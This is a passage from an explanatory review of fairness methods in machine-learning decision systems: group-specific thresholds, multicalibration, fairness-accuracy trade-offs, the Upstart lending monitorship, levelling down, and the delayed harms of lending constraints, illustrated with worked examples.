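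*Where to Intervene?* (2026) reached a different ranking with models trained on synthetic records, which were generated with added noise to protect the privacy of the people in the original data. Among the training methods it tested, the reductions method gave the best balance of fairness and accuracy, with small but consistent improvements, but its grid-search version was unreliable. Changing the data or adjusting the finished model reduced the gaps more. Cruz and Hardt found that neither constrained training nor changing the data beat adjusting a good unconstrained model with group-specific thresholds.

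Label bias can also distort most of these tests, because they measure accuracy against the records that the model learned from. Defrance and colleagues avoided this by using a dataset of 856 school students with two sets of labels: people's guesses about who would succeed, and what actually happened. They trained every model on the guesses. Fairer models were less accurate when measured against the guesses but more accurate when measured against the real outcomes. The methods that had looked best on the guesses did worse on the real outcomes. The dataset is small, and few others record both kinds of label, so nobody knows how often the ranking would reverse on other data.

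## Can a finished model be made fairer by changing its scores or thresholds?

Many organisations cannot retrain the models they use. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* points out that vendors retrain on their own schedule and that some services return predictions without showing how the model works. These organisations can still adjust a model's scores, thresholds or decisions after training, which researchers call post-processing.

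Hardt, Price and Srebro developed the standard method for equalised odds in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016). An organisation needs past scores or decisions, along with each person's group and actual outcome, to set up the method. It then needs only a new person's score or decision and their group to apply it.

### Finding rates that both groups can reach

The method begins with a graph for each group, with the false positive rate on the horizontal axis and the true positive rate on the vertical axis. The lender's model is at (20%, 80%) for group A and (10%, 70%) for group B. Refusing everyone would put the lender at (0%, 0%), and approving everyone would put it at (100%, 100%). By choosing at random between these options and the model's decision, the lender can reach any point on the straight lines that join them. Those lines mark the best rates it can achieve for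 each group. Equalised odds requires both groups to be at the same point, so that point must lie where the two groups' achievable rates overlap.

Suppose first that the lender sees only the model's yes-or-no decisions. For each group, the lender chooses the probability of approving someone the model approved and the probability of approving someone it refused, which makes four probabilities in total. The error rate and the true and false positive rates are all linear in these four numbers. Finding the most accurate choice that gives both groups the same true and false positive rates is therefore a small linear programme, which standard software solves quickly.

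For the lender, the solution is a true positive rate of 72.7% and a false positive rate of 18.2% in both groups. The lender reaches these rates by randomly refusing one in eleven of the group A applicants whom the model approved and randomly approving one in eleven of the group B applicants whom it refused. Accuracy falls from 81% to 77.3%. About 44 people in group A who would have repaid lose their loans, while 11 such people in group B gain one. Most of the change is therefore levelling down, which means closing the gap by making the better-off group worse off.

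Scores allow a better correction because they rank people within each group. Each threshold gives one point on the graph, and these points form the group's receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. Assume that group B's curve passes through (10%, 70%) and (20%, 80%). The lender can leave group A's threshold unchanged and lower group B's, as described earlier, to move group B to the second point. Overall accuracy falls only to 80%, because the 40 extra repayers offset most of the 60 extra defaulters.

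Demographic parity costs the lender more. If group A's selection rate stays at 56%, the lender has to approve 120 of the 560 group B applicants it still refuses. If the score cannot rank those applicants, the lender must approve each with a probability of about 0.214. That adds about 17 people who repay and 103 who default.

| Version | Group A: true / false positive rate | Group B: true / false positive rate | Selection rates, A / B | Accuracy |
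|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 80% / 20% | 70% / 10% | 56% / 34% | 81% |
| Equalised odds, decisions only | 72.7% / 18.2% | 72.7% / 18.2% | 50.9% / 40% | 77.3% |
| Equalised odds, new threshold for B | 80% / 20% | 80% / 20% | 56% / 44% | 80% |
| Demographic parity | 80% / 20% | 84.3% / 37.1% | 56% / 56% | 75.7% |

The two curves in this example happen to meet at a useful point, but often they meet only at the corners, where the lender approves everyone or no one. Suppose the score identified 85% of group A's repayers at a false positive rate of 20%. The point (20%, 80%) would then lie below group A's curve, and no single threshold would reach it. The lender would need two thresholds for group A, approving everyone above the higher one, refusing everyone below the lower one, and approving those in between at random, with a fixed probability. Equal opportunity avoids this problem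 because it requires only equal true positive rates, so one fixed threshold per group is enough.

*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) reports proofs that group-specific thresholds are also the best rule for demographic parity. For equal precision, however, the best rule may be an upper limit on the score, which selects a group's least promising people and passes over its most promising ones.

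Hardt and colleagues tried the method on 301,536 US credit scores from 2003, with race as the protected attribute. They assumed a lender that breaks even on customers with an 82% chance of not defaulting. A single threshold for everyone kept 99.3% of the maximum profit, equal opportunity 92.8%, equalised odds 80.2% and demographic parity 69.8%. Equalised odds reduced profit because the scores predicted default better for white customers than for others, and the lender had to classify everyone as poorly as the group that was hardest to predict. This made it slightly harder for non-defaulters of every race to get a loan.

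A lender that changes its thresholds can make more loans, but an organisation with a fixed number of places can only move them from one group to another. *Fairness Theatre* (2026) makes this point about vendors' systems that warn when students are struggling. At realistic thresholds, these systems flag about 8% to 25% of students, so a new threshold mainly changes which students get the limited support.

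### Do thresholds match constrained training?

Hardt and colleagues proved that adjusting a model's results after training loses little accuracy compared with considering fairness throughout training, if the model's score is good enough. If the score's true and false positive rates are within one percentage point of those given by the best possible estimate of each person's probability of the outcome, at every threshold in both groups, then thresholding the score to satisfy equalised odds gives an error rate at most about 2.8 percentage points higher than that of the best model that satisfies equalised odds.

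Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, tested whether real scores are that good. They trained 11,000 models in 11 set-ups on six datasets of 49,000 to 2.3 million records each. They combined four ordinary types of model with five fairness methods, including the reductions method, and tried 50 settings of each combination.

Cruz and Hardt argue that earlier comparisons had two flaws. Researchers usually set thresholds to reach exact equality, while the rival methods left some gap and so kept more accuracy. The rival methods also often started from a better underlying model. Cruz and Hardt dealt with both flaws by "unprocessing" every model, which means choosing new thresholds for each group to maximize accuracy, ignoring fairness. This shows how good a constrained model's underlying scores are. They then took the model with the highest accuracy after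 unprocessing and set thresholds on it for each tolerated gap, in steps of one point.

In every set-up, that one model with adjusted thresholds matched or beat all the others at every size of gap, within statistical uncertainty. Training with the reductions method also took about ten times as long as training an ordinary model. But on three of the five census tasks, the most accurate model after unprocessing had been trained with a fairness method, which had evidently produced better scores. Cruz and Hardt also extended the linear programme to allow approximate equality. In their example, a tolerance of 5 points removed the need for random decisions.

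Hardt helped invent the method being tested, but the result fits the theory, and the comparison was unusually careful. It covers only tabular data, not images or text, and only one fairness criterion, equalised odds. *A Unified Post-Processing Framework for Group Fairness in Classification* (2024) reports more mixed results. Constrained training could reach higher accuracy, but in most cases it could not reduce the gap between groups as far as post-processing did, especially with more than two outcomes. Post-processing also gave fairer results when the scores were calibrated first.

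Thresholds can look worse than they are when judged by accuracy. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025) tested thresholds chosen to maximise the average of the true positive and true negative rates. For the worst-served combination of traits, accuracy fell by 13.3 points, but that average fell by only 3.2 points. Most of the apparent loss therefore came from a change in the mix of errors.

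### When the finished model has lost too much

Post-processing cannot restore information that the model has discarded. Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2017) showed how severe this loss can be in *Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors*. Suppose that half of all applicants repay, that group membership alone correctly predicts repayment for 95% of them, and that savings records do so for 90%, with the errors of the two predictors unrelated. A model trained only to minimize wrong decisions will ignore savings, approving everyone in one group and refusing everyone in the other.

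Those decisions are the same for every member of a group, so the only way to equalise the error rates is to treat everybody alike, which gives an accuracy of 50%. A model that used only the savings record would have been 90% accurate and satisfied equalised odds exactly.

This is consistent with the theorem of Hardt and colleagues, which assumes a good estimate of each person's probability of repaying. Such an estimate would use savings as well as group, and thresholds could then recover the 90% accurate rule. The danger is greatest when a vendor supplies only decisions, or when the developer has restricted the model to a few features. Cruz and Hardt found no sign of the problem in their data. Woodworth and colleagues recommend constraining the model during training, then using fresh data to correct any remaining unfairness.

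Sakata and Fukuchi try to prevent the loss by preparing the model for later adjustment. Moving from an ordinary threshold to one that gives exact demographic parity reverses the decisions for people whose scores lie between the two. If the organisation later accepts a larger gap between groups, it can restore some of those decisions. Restoring approval for someone with a 70% chance of repaying gains more accuracy than restoring it for someone with a 55% chance. Their training method therefore pushes scores between the two thresholds towards the exact-parity threshold, so that a small relaxation recovers a lot of accuracy.

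The method gave a better overall trade-off than ordinary thresholding on two image datasets and two tabular datasets, although a constrained training method scored higher on one of the two summary measures on two of the four. It has been tested only for demographic parity between two groups. It also requires the organisation to control the training, so it does not help one that buys its model from a vendor.

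Even where the law allows group-specific thresholds, an organisation can apply them only if it knows each person's group when it makes the decision. *Randomized multi-class classification under system constraints* (Chzhen, Hebiri and Taturyan, 2025) also covers the case where the group is unknown. Its method uses a person's other features to estimate the probability that they belong to each group, then uses that probability to adjust the penalty attached to each possible decision. For demographic parity, the adjustment is proportional to the probability divided by the group's share of the population, minus one. If a lender's applicants are split equally between two groups, the factor for group B is 0.8 ÷ 0.5 − 1 = 0.6 for an applicant with an 80% chance of belonging to it, and zero for one with a 50% chance. A person whose features are unusual for their group therefore gets little of the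 correction, or even the correction meant for the other group.

### Correcting scores for many overlapping groups

As with training constraints, data become too sparse for setting thresholds when people belong to several groups at once, since ten overlapping groups can produce 1,024 combinations. Multicalibration instead corrects the scores. In *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017) call a model multicalibrated for a collection of groups if its scores are calibrated, within a small tolerance α, in every group. The groups may overlap and need not involve a protected attribute. The collection might include every sufficiently large group that someone could describe with four features, such as young, self-employed women who rent.

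Multicalibration is much stronger than calibration for two or three large groups, which still allows a lender to give everyone in a district the same average score. If the group descriptions it covers include one that picks out the district's reliable borrowers, multicalibration requires accurate scores for them too.

The correction is a loop:

1. Sort people into narrow bands by score.
2. For each group and band, compare the average score with the share of people who had the outcome.
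3. If the difference exceeds α, shift the scores of those people by that amount.
4. Repeat until no difference exceeds α, because correcting one group can upset another that overlaps with it.

Suppose 200 of the lender's 2,000 applicants are self-employed renters with scores of about 0.4, but 60% of them repay. The loop raises their scores by 0.2, which lowers the total squared error by 200 × 0.2² = 8, or 0.004 per applicant. Every correction lowers the squared error, which cannot fall below zero, so the loop must end. For the same reason, Hébert-Johnson and colleagues can guarantee that the corrected scores are no less accurate, measured by squared error, than the original scores. The guarantee applies to new people only if every group in the collection is large enough.

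Multicalibration does not equalise error rates. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues defend this with a weather example. A forecaster gives an 80% chance of rain for each of ten days in one city, where it rains on eight, and a 20% chance for each of ten days in another, where it rains on two. The forecasts are calibrated, but the sunny days in the first city had a much higher forecast chance of rain than those in the second. Nobody could have told in advance which days would be sunny, so they argue that the difference is not necessarily a sign of discrimination. They also assume that the recorded outcomes are sound, so multicalibration does not protect against label bias.

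It is less clear how often a well-trained model needs the correction. In *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?*, Hansen, Devic and colleagues (2024) ran multicalibration algorithms more than 45,000 times, on nine datasets with 10 to 20 overlapping groups each. They measured the calibration error of the worst-off group on a scale from 0 to 1. For neural networks, random forests and logistic regression on tables of data, the algorithms mostly reduced this error by 0 to 0.01, but by 0.03 to 0.07 on mortgage data. For models with poorly calibrated scores, the reduction was usually 0.05 or more. However, isotonic regression, an older method that adjusts all scores together without looking at groups, often did nearly as well.

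Multicalibration produced larger gains for images and text. In one model that classified medical images, it cut the worst group's error from 0.07 to 0.02. In a model that detected toxic comments, it cut that error from 0.06 to 0.043, but isotonic regression cut it to 0.032. Multicalibration also needs data that the developer could otherwise use for training. In one mortgage example, setting aside enough data for the best result lowered accuracy by about 2%.

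Tax, Haimovich and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic in *MCGrad*. They built a version for the technology company Meta that needs only a list of features, not a list of groups. It fits small decision trees to find where the scores are wrong, repeats this with the corrected scores, and stops when results on held-out data no longer improve. On 11 public datasets, it cut a measure of multicalibration error by 56% on average. The starting model in those tests was a plain logistic regression, so some of the improvement may have come from adding a more powerful model on top.

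Results from Meta's own systems do not have that weakness. In live tests on 27 models that already used decision trees and a standard calibration method, the new version did significantly better on 24. But those tests measured overall predictive performance, so they show that the correction is useful to the company but not how much any protected group gained. For an organisation with a well-calibrated model and ordinary tabular data, Hansen and colleagues' results suggest checking the groups first and trying isotonic regression before anything more complicated.

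The two kinds of post-processing can also be combined. *Multicalibrated Regression for Downstream Fairness* (2022) starts from multicalibrated scores to make fair decisions when groups overlap, which avoids handling every combination of groups separately.

### Treating similar people differently

Group-specific thresholds conflict with the idea that similar people should receive similar decisions. After the lender's correction, an applicant from group B can get a loan with a score that would be too low in group A. Random decisions conflict with it more, since even two people in the same group with the same score can get different answers.

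An organisation can limit how many people this affects by accepting a small gap, as in Cruz and Hardt's example, or by choosing equal opportunity, which needs no coin tosses. *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning* (2026) describes reject-option methods, which change decisions only within a band of scores around the threshold, where the model is least certain. Applicants with equal scores inside that band may still be treated differently.

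Besides noting that "similar" is hard to define, Hardt and colleagues argue that their method moves the burden of uncertainty from the group to the decision-maker. A lender that can simply refuse borrowers in a small group has little reason to learn which of them are reliable. Under the method, poor predictions for that group reduce the lender's profit, and the lender can respond by collecting better data. This is a good argument about incentives, but some of the burden still falls on borrowers. When only yes-or-no decisions were available, 44 reliable borrowers in group A lost loans.

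Group-specific thresholds can remove unequal treatment or create it, depending on facts that can't be learned from the scores alone. Hardt and colleagues construct two cases. In the first, the score combines a person's financial activity with a feature that indicates only their group, such as the language they speak at home. People in different groups with the same financial activity get different scores, and group-specific thresholds cancel the difference. In the second, the score depends only on income, which is all that matters for repayment, but incomes differ between the groups. Group-specific thresholds then treat people with equal incomes differently. The researchers chose the numbers so that scores, groups and outcomes have exactly the same statistical pattern in both cases. A lender with only those three columns of data therefore cannot tell which case it is in, and has to find out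 what the score is based on.

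## How much accuracy does fairness cost, and who pays?

Closing a gap between groups means changing some of a model's decisions, and if the model was already as accurate as possible, the changes can only lower its accuracy. For the made-up lender, giving group B its own threshold to equalise error rates lowered accuracy by 1 point, while demographic parity lowered it by 5.3 points. Results from real organisations range from no measurable loss to a loss that a company refused to accept.

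### The fairness-accuracy frontier

Of all the models the lender could train, it can discard many because another model is more accurate and has a smaller gap between groups. The remaining models form the fairness-accuracy frontier, where the lender cannot gain accuracy without widening the gap, or narrow the gap without losing accuracy. *Fairness vs Performance* (2026) defines the frontier more broadly, replacing accuracy with how well a decision rule achieves the decision-maker's goal. Accuracy can differ from this measure because a lender may lose far more on a default than it earns on a repaid loan.

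A lender that knows each applicant's true chance of repaying, as far as the data can reveal it, makes the fewest mistakes by approving everyone with a chance above 50%. If that rule satisfies the fairness constraint, the constraint doesn't reduce accuracy. Otherwise the lender has to reverse some decisions. Approving an applicant with a 45% chance is right 45% of the time and refusing them is right 55% of the time, so approving them loses 0.1 correct decisions on average. In general, a reversal loses |2p − 1| correct decisions on average, where p is the chance of repaying, so the loss is zero only when p is exactly 50%.

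Reversing the decisions closest to the threshold loses the least accuracy, so the best constrained rule sets a separate threshold for each group. Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017) reached the same result for pretrial release in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*. They maximised public safety under several definitions of fairness, and the best rules applied different risk thresholds to different races. They found that meeting these definitions can substantially reduce public safety, and that maximising safety alone can produce stark racial disparities.

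The loss of accuracy is small at first and then grows quickly. For example, another lender might have 1,000 group B applicants whose chances of repaying are spread evenly from 0 to 100%. It starts with a threshold of 50% and lowers it for this group only.

| New threshold | Extra approvals | Would repay | Would default | Correct decisions lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 50 | 23.75 | 26.25 | 2.5 |
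| 40% | 100 | 45 | 55 | 10 |
| 30% | 200 | 80 | 120 | 40 |

The loss quadruples each time the number of extra approvals doubles. A lender that needs only a small correction will therefore lose little, but one that needs a large correction may lose a lot.

### Why the real cost may be smaller

This argument assumes that the lender starts with the best possible model and that its records are right. Often neither is true.

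A model in use rarely achieves the best possible trade-off between accuracy and fairness. Its developers may have chosen poor training settings or left out useful data, and fixing such faults can improve both. Defrance and colleagues cite a benchmark by Islam and colleagues in which sensible tuning of a model's settings reduced unfairness without loss of performance.

Many models may also have the same accuracy but different gaps between groups, which researchers call model multiplicity. The lender's original model approved 280 repayers and 60 defaulters in group B. A second model might treat group A exactly as before but approve 310 repayers and 90 defaulters in group B. The 30 extra correct decisions would offset the 30 extra errors, so accuracy would stay at 81%, while the impact ratio would rise from 0.61 to 0.71. If the second model also serves the lender's purpose about as well, it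 is a less discriminatory alternative. Equal accuracy doesn't guarantee that, because 30 extra defaults may cost the lender more than it earns on 30 extra repaid loans.

Finding such models takes work. *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* (Cen, Karthik and colleagues, 2025) cites a proof that finding the least discriminatory alternative is NP-hard, so nobody knows a fast method that works in every case. An alternative that looks better on one dataset may not be better on another. But an organisation only needs an alternative that improves on its current model, not the best one.

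Finally, some of the measured loss may not be real. Suppose the lender's records wrongly list 50 of group B's repayers as defaulters. A model that approves those 50 people is right, but when scored against the records it is marked wrong 50 times, which is 2.5 points of accuracy across 2,000 applicants. Defrance and colleagues cite theoretical work by Wick and colleagues and by Dutta and colleagues showing that fairness need not reduce accuracy when researchers score the model against less biased labels. Their own results on school students, described earlier, fit this. But label bias explains a loss only if the errors are in the direction that the constraint corrects. If the groups' true base rates differ, demographic parity will still reduce accuracy, even with perfect records.

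### What researchers have measured

Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020) report the most encouraging results in *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*. They studied four programmes that could not help everyone in need. Three were projects with government agencies, and the fourth used public data from a crowdfunding charity.

| Programme | What the model selected | Groups compared |
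|---|---|---|
| Mental health outreach in Johnson County, Kansas | 500 people at risk of returning to jail | White and non-white people |
| Housing inspections in San José, California | Buildings at risk of serious safety violations | Poorer and richer neighbourhoods |
| Student support in El Salvador | 10,000 students at risk of dropping out | Students who were old for their grade, and others |
| School crowdfunding in the United States | 1,000 requests at risk of getting no funding | Poorer and richer schools |

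The researchers kept the number of places fixed and set a separate threshold for each group to equalise true positive rates, so that people in need had the same chance of getting help whatever their group. They chose the thresholds on data from one period and tested them on the next, as an agency would have to. They measured accuracy by precision.

Before the adjustment, every programme had a large gap in true positive rates. In Kansas, the rate was 50% higher for white people than for non-white people, and the largest gap, among students in El Salvador, was 250%. The adjustment greatly reduced the gaps and changed precision by no more than 1 percentage point in any programme, and none of these changes in precision was statistically significant. In Kansas, it also closed a gap between Black and white people that had ranged from 40% to 100%, although results for Hispanic people, who made up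 about a tenth of the total, varied more from one period to the next.

In the first Kansas test, every unadjusted model that Rodolfa and colleagues trained had a significant gap, so relying on model multiplicity and picking the fairest one would not have solved the problem. Using the best model for each group was more complicated and did no better than adjusting the thresholds of a single good model.

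These results make sense if most of the changes involve people near the threshold. Suppose the Kansas outreach workers replace 50 people who have a 52% chance of returning to jail with 50 who have a 47% chance. They can expect to reach 2.5 fewer people who will return, which lowers precision on a list of 500 by half a point. But the study covers only programmes that offer help to a limited number of people, and only one measure of fairness. A 1-point loss also matters more on a long list, because it amounts to 5 people in Kansas but 100 students in El Salvador.

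Stricter constraints can reduce accuracy much more. In *Software Fairness Dilemma*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) tested eight fairness methods on 44 prediction tasks built from five datasets, several protected attributes and four types of model. They also tried lowering the disadvantaged group's threshold until both groups had the same selection rate. On the 32 tasks with one protected attribute, this was significantly less accurate than MirrorFair, the best of the eight methods, in 24 tasks and more accurate in none. When base rates differ, equal selection rates can require an organisation to reverse decisions far from the threshold, where each reversal reduces accuracy most.

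Other comparisons found that the loss of accuracy depends on the details. In *Fairness on a Budget, Across the Board*, Parziale, Voria and colleagues trained 5,940 models to see whether ordinary engineering steps, such as rescaling features or filling in missing values, also make models fairer. The results depended on the dataset and the set-up. The paper also cites an earlier comparison of seven fairness methods, which found that they can reduce accuracy and vary in effectiveness.

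A fairness method's loss of accuracy should be compared with a baseline. The Fairea benchmark, which Defrance and colleagues describe, provides one by changing a model's decisions at random to narrow the gap between groups. A method that loses more accuracy than these random changes for the same reduction in the gap is not worth using.

### The search for an alternative at Upstart

Upstart runs a platform through which banks and investors make consumer loans. Its model uses unusual data, including applicants' education. In 2020, the NAACP Legal Defense Fund and the Student Borrower Protection Center raised concerns that this could disadvantage people of colour. Upstart agreed to let the law firm Relman Colfax and a team of statisticians monitor the model and publish what they found. Few companies have allowed outsiders to search for alternatives to a model in commercial use.

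The third report, Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network’s Lending Model* (2022), found that Black applicants' approval rate was less than 90% of white applicants' rate. The monitor searched for alternative models when the ratio was below 90%, a stricter threshold than the four-fifths rule's 80%. It retrained the model with many combinations of Upstart's existing variables and many training settings, and measured the error and the approval gap each time. It would not recommend an alternative that created a large gap for another group or significantly worsened an existing one. It examined two alternatives closely.

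| Compared with Upstart's model | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Upstart's error measure | 4.8 points worse | 15.3 points worse |
| Approval gaps | Smaller for Black and Hispanic applicants | No group below 90% |
| Loans that applicants accept | +3.7% | +10.5% |
| Expected profit for banks and investors | −3.6% | −12.2% |

Upstart would have gained directly from both alternatives, because it earns a fee on every loan an applicant accepts. The banks and investors who fund the loans would have earned less, and if they took their money elsewhere, Upstart would have suffered too. Relman Colfax advises caution about the profit figures, which assume the original model's predictions are correct. Its tests suggested that the model predicts too many defaults. The training data also cover only applicants Upstart approved, so they cannot show how many refused applicants would have repaid.

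Upstart and the monitor disagreed about how much extra error is acceptable. Upstart tests a model by dividing past loans into several parts, measuring the error on each part after training on the others, and averaging the results. The monitor calculated that this average had a standard error of 10 points, so on similar data it would fall within 10 points of the reported figure about 68% of the time. It argued that Upstart had accepted this uncertainty when it adopted the model, so an alternative whose error was within the same range would serve the business about as well. Model 2 is within that range, but Model 4 is not.

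Upstart instead compares two models by training both on the same parts of the data, taking the difference between their errors each time, and testing whether the average difference is above zero. A difficult batch of loans raises the error of both models, so much of the noise cancels out and the test can detect differences far smaller than 10 points. An alternative model that is consistently a little worse will therefore fail the test.

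The monitor also had some evidence that small differences may not last. In one experiment, an alternative model was 8.9 points worse than the original on loans from the same period as the training data, but only 0.4 points worse on loans from early 2019. The monitor split these later loans into five parts, and the alternative did better on two of them. The experiment was imperfect because the monitor had used the later loans when choosing the alternative's variables.

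Upstart's method is the better way to tell whether one model is less accurate than another. The monitor's range also depends on how much testing a company does. It shrinks from 10 points to about 5 if Upstart uses 15 measurements instead of 5, and there is no obvious reason why more testing should reduce the loss of accuracy that is acceptable for the sake of fairness. But Upstart's test does not show whether a difference matters to the business. Upstart does not usually replace its model for an improvement of less than 1 point, because of the cost of updating it. Some lenders set a fixed limit instead, such as a 5% fall in their chosen measure of accuracy.

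According to the last report, Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network’s Lending Model* (2024), Upstart adopted the 90% trigger, an improved search and most of the other recommendations, but never agreed to the tolerance for extra error. A joint statement on Upstart's website includes its objection that the monitor's approach would unacceptably compromise accuracy. Upstart proposed its own method of finding alternatives, which it said could substantially reduce the gaps, but the monitor did not verify this. Model 2 never went into use, because Upstart had updated the original model before the analysis was finished.

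Relman Colfax says that, in its experience, less discriminatory alternatives often perform somewhat worse than the original model, because developers optimised the original on the same measure they use to judge the alternatives. A lender that insists on equal performance will therefore rarely, if ever, adopt a less discriminatory model, however thorough its search.

### Estimating the frontier from small models

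The monitor had access to Upstart's data and model. A person who alleges discrimination usually has neither, and cannot afford to train a large model, although US law may require them to show that a less discriminatory alternative exists. Cen and colleagues therefore propose estimating a large model's frontier from small ones:

1. Train small models on a sample of the company's data, each with a different penalty on the gap between groups. The best of them trace out a frontier for small models.
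2. Fit the formula below to that frontier.
3. Enter the size of the company's model and of its training data, which gives an estimate of the frontier for models of that size.
4. Check how far the company's model is from that frontier.

The formula has the form

loss = C₁ + C₂/N^C₃ + C₂/D^C₄ + s(gap),

where N is the number of parameters in the model, D is the number of training examples, and s is a curve that depends on three more constants. Loss here is the smooth measure of error used in training. The size of the model and of its data shifts the whole frontier up or down but does not change its shape, so small models can reveal the shape for large ones. Suppose a company's model has a gap of 20 points, and the estimated frontier reaches the same loss with a gap of 12. A model of the same size should then exist that performs as well and has a gap 8 points smaller.

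The formula has seven constants, so Cen and colleagues say that as few as seven small models could be enough to fit it. But seven models would leave no extra measurements to check whether the formula is right. The models would also have to differ in size, or researchers could not estimate how loss changes with size. In their own test, Cen and colleagues trained 300 models at every size they tried, three for each of 100 penalty weights.

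That test used 10,000 made-up people with 20 features each. The formula matched the measured frontiers closely but not perfectly, and several sets of constants fitted about equally well. This ambiguity is a problem because the method relies on extrapolation, and curves that match for small models may diverge for large ones. The researchers varied the size of the model but not the amount of data.

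The theory assumes that group membership shifts everyone's log-odds of the outcome by the same amount. The synthetic data followed this rule, but real data may not. The method also measures the gap in average scores, which may differ from the gap in approvals.

Cen and colleagues consider their estimates conservative, because better models than the ones a claimant trains almost always exist. That is true of the small models, but extrapolating from them to large ones could still introduce errors. Until someone tests the method on real data and a large model, such an estimate may justify asking a company for more information, but it would be weak proof that an alternative exists.

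### One group's gain and another's loss

An overall loss of accuracy does not show which groups bear it. Chen and colleagues measured how applying the eight methods to the 32 tasks with one protected attribute affected each group. They ran each of the 256 combinations 20 times.

| Significant change in selection rate | Rose | Fell | No significant change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disadvantaged group | 64.1% | 3.1% | 32.8% |
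| Advantaged group | 7.4% | 52.0% | 40.6% |

Reweighting raised the disadvantaged group's selection rate from 34.8% to 38.5% on average and lowered the advantaged group's from 48.9% to 44.6%. True positive rates moved in the same directions. When Chen and colleagues divided people into four groups using two protected attributes, the least favoured group's selection rate rose in 67.9% of cases and the most favoured group's fell in 48.8%. The second most favoured group was about as likely to gain as to lose.

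Chen and colleagues call this pattern zero-sum, although the gains and losses did not cancel out exactly. They also report that the advantaged group tended to lose more when the gap shrank more, but this is partly arithmetic, since the gap is the difference between the two groups' rates. The disadvantaged group's false positive rate usually rose as well, so some of the people who gained a favourable decision did not have the outcome the model was meant to predict. Whether that helps them depends on the decision, as the loan example below shows.

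MirrorFair combines predictions from a model trained on real data and one trained on altered data. Chen and colleagues avoided most of the losses by applying it only to the disadvantaged group and leaving other decisions unchanged. Compared with applying MirrorFair to everybody, this gave the advantaged group a higher selection rate in 19 of 32 tasks and the disadvantaged group the same rate in 31. Accuracy did not differ significantly in 28 tasks. But the gap in selection rates was larger in 16, and the overall selection rate rose by 3.3 points instead of 2.3. The advantaged group keeps more favourable decisions because the organisation makes more of them overall, which it cannot do if it has a fixed number of places.

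### Levelling down

A worse possible result is levelling down, in which one group is harmed and nobody gains. Suppose a screening model finds 90% of the patients with a disease in group A and 70% in group B, and each group has 1,000 such patients. A hospital could equalise the true positive rates by making the model worse for group A until it finds only 70% there too. Another 200 patients would then go undiagnosed, and nobody in group B would be better off. A constraint that limits only the gap between groups allows this, and most of the lender's correction of yes-or-no decisions was levelling down.

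Chen and colleagues describe earlier studies that found levelling down in practice. Zietlow and colleagues tested fairness methods on image tasks and found that they reduced performance for every group, and most for the group that had been best off. Another study found that fairness methods for images and text harmed the best-off group without helping the worst-off.

Zietlow and colleagues think the cause is that large image models fit their training examples almost perfectly even under a constraint, and then perform worse on new data. The results for tables of data are consistent with this explanation, because those models still made errors on 9% of their training examples on average, and the effects on each group were similar in training and testing. But nobody has shown that this difference is the cause.

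Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell criticised levelling down in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) and argued for minimum standards instead. The hospital could require the model to find at least 80% of patients in every group:

minimise err(h) subject to TPR ≥ 80% in group A and in group B.

Making the model worse for group A does not help meet this requirement. The hospital has to find 100 more patients in group B, for example by lowering the threshold for that group or paying for a second test. Group A can stay at 90%, so a gap of 10 points remains. Once every group reaches the minimum standard, the hospital has no further reason under that standard to accept worse results for group A, as it could under a minimax method.

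Lowering the threshold in group B to meet a minimum standard sends more healthy people for unnecessary tests, and someone has to justify setting the minimum at 80%. If the complaint is about unequal treatment itself, a remaining gap of 10 points may not satisfy the disadvantaged group. But where a mistake means a missed disease, equality that leaves more people ill is hard to defend.

### When a favourable decision does harm

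A fairness constraint can also hurt the group it is meant to help. *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (Lydia Liu and colleagues, 2018) shows this with a model of lending in which a borrower's credit score rises after a repaid loan and falls after a default. Extra loans to a disadvantaged group raise its average score if enough borrowers repay, but lower it if too many default.

Suppose a repaid loan adds 75 points to a borrower's score and a default removes 150. The expected change for someone with a chance p of repaying is 75p − 150(1 − p), which is positive only if p is above two-thirds. Applied to the 1,000 people in the made-up lender's group B, this gives:

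| Version | Repaid loans | Defaults | Average change in group B's scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 280 | 60 | +12 points |
| Equalised odds, new threshold for B | 320 | 120 | +6 points |
| Demographic parity | 337 | 223 | −8 points |

Equalised odds halves the improvement in group B's scores, and demographic parity turns it into a decline. Lower scores would make it harder for the group to borrow in future.

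The opposite can happen if the lender is more cautious than is best for its borrowers. Suppose it breaks even on people with an 82% chance of repaying and approves no one below that. Lending to group B applicants with chances between 67% and 82% would then raise the group's average score, although the lender would lose money on them. A moderate constraint would help the group, but a stricter one that also brought in applicants with chances well below 67% could undo the benefit.

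These results assume that the lender correctly estimates each person's chance of repaying. If the lender underestimates that chance for group B, the extra borrowers will default less often than expected and the constraint is more likely to help. The model also covers only one round of lending and, unlike Penn and Patty's, does not let people change their behaviour in response. It counts only the effect on credit scores, although a loan that damages someone's score may still have paid for an urgent repair.

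Relman Colfax checked for this danger at Upstart by comparing how well the models identified people who went on to default. Model 2 did as well as the original at every level of risk. Model 4 would have wrongly flagged fewer people who repaid, but it would also have missed slightly more of those who defaulted. Relman Colfax did not track what happened to borrowers after a default, so the comparison does not measure delayed harm directly. It suggests, though, that the smaller correction could have widened access to credit without adding much of this risk.

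### Should the institution bear the cost?

Someone could accept all the figures in these studies and still think a remedy worthwhile, though many of the studies count a fall in an institution's accuracy or profit against it. A model without a constraint also harms the people it wrongly refuses. A bank can spread a small loss over thousands of loans, while a person who is refused a loan bears the whole loss. Businesses also accept other costs, such as building wheelchair ramps, so that more people can use their services. Relman Colfax does not rule out that a court or regulator might sometimes require an alternative that reduces performance more than the one it recommended.

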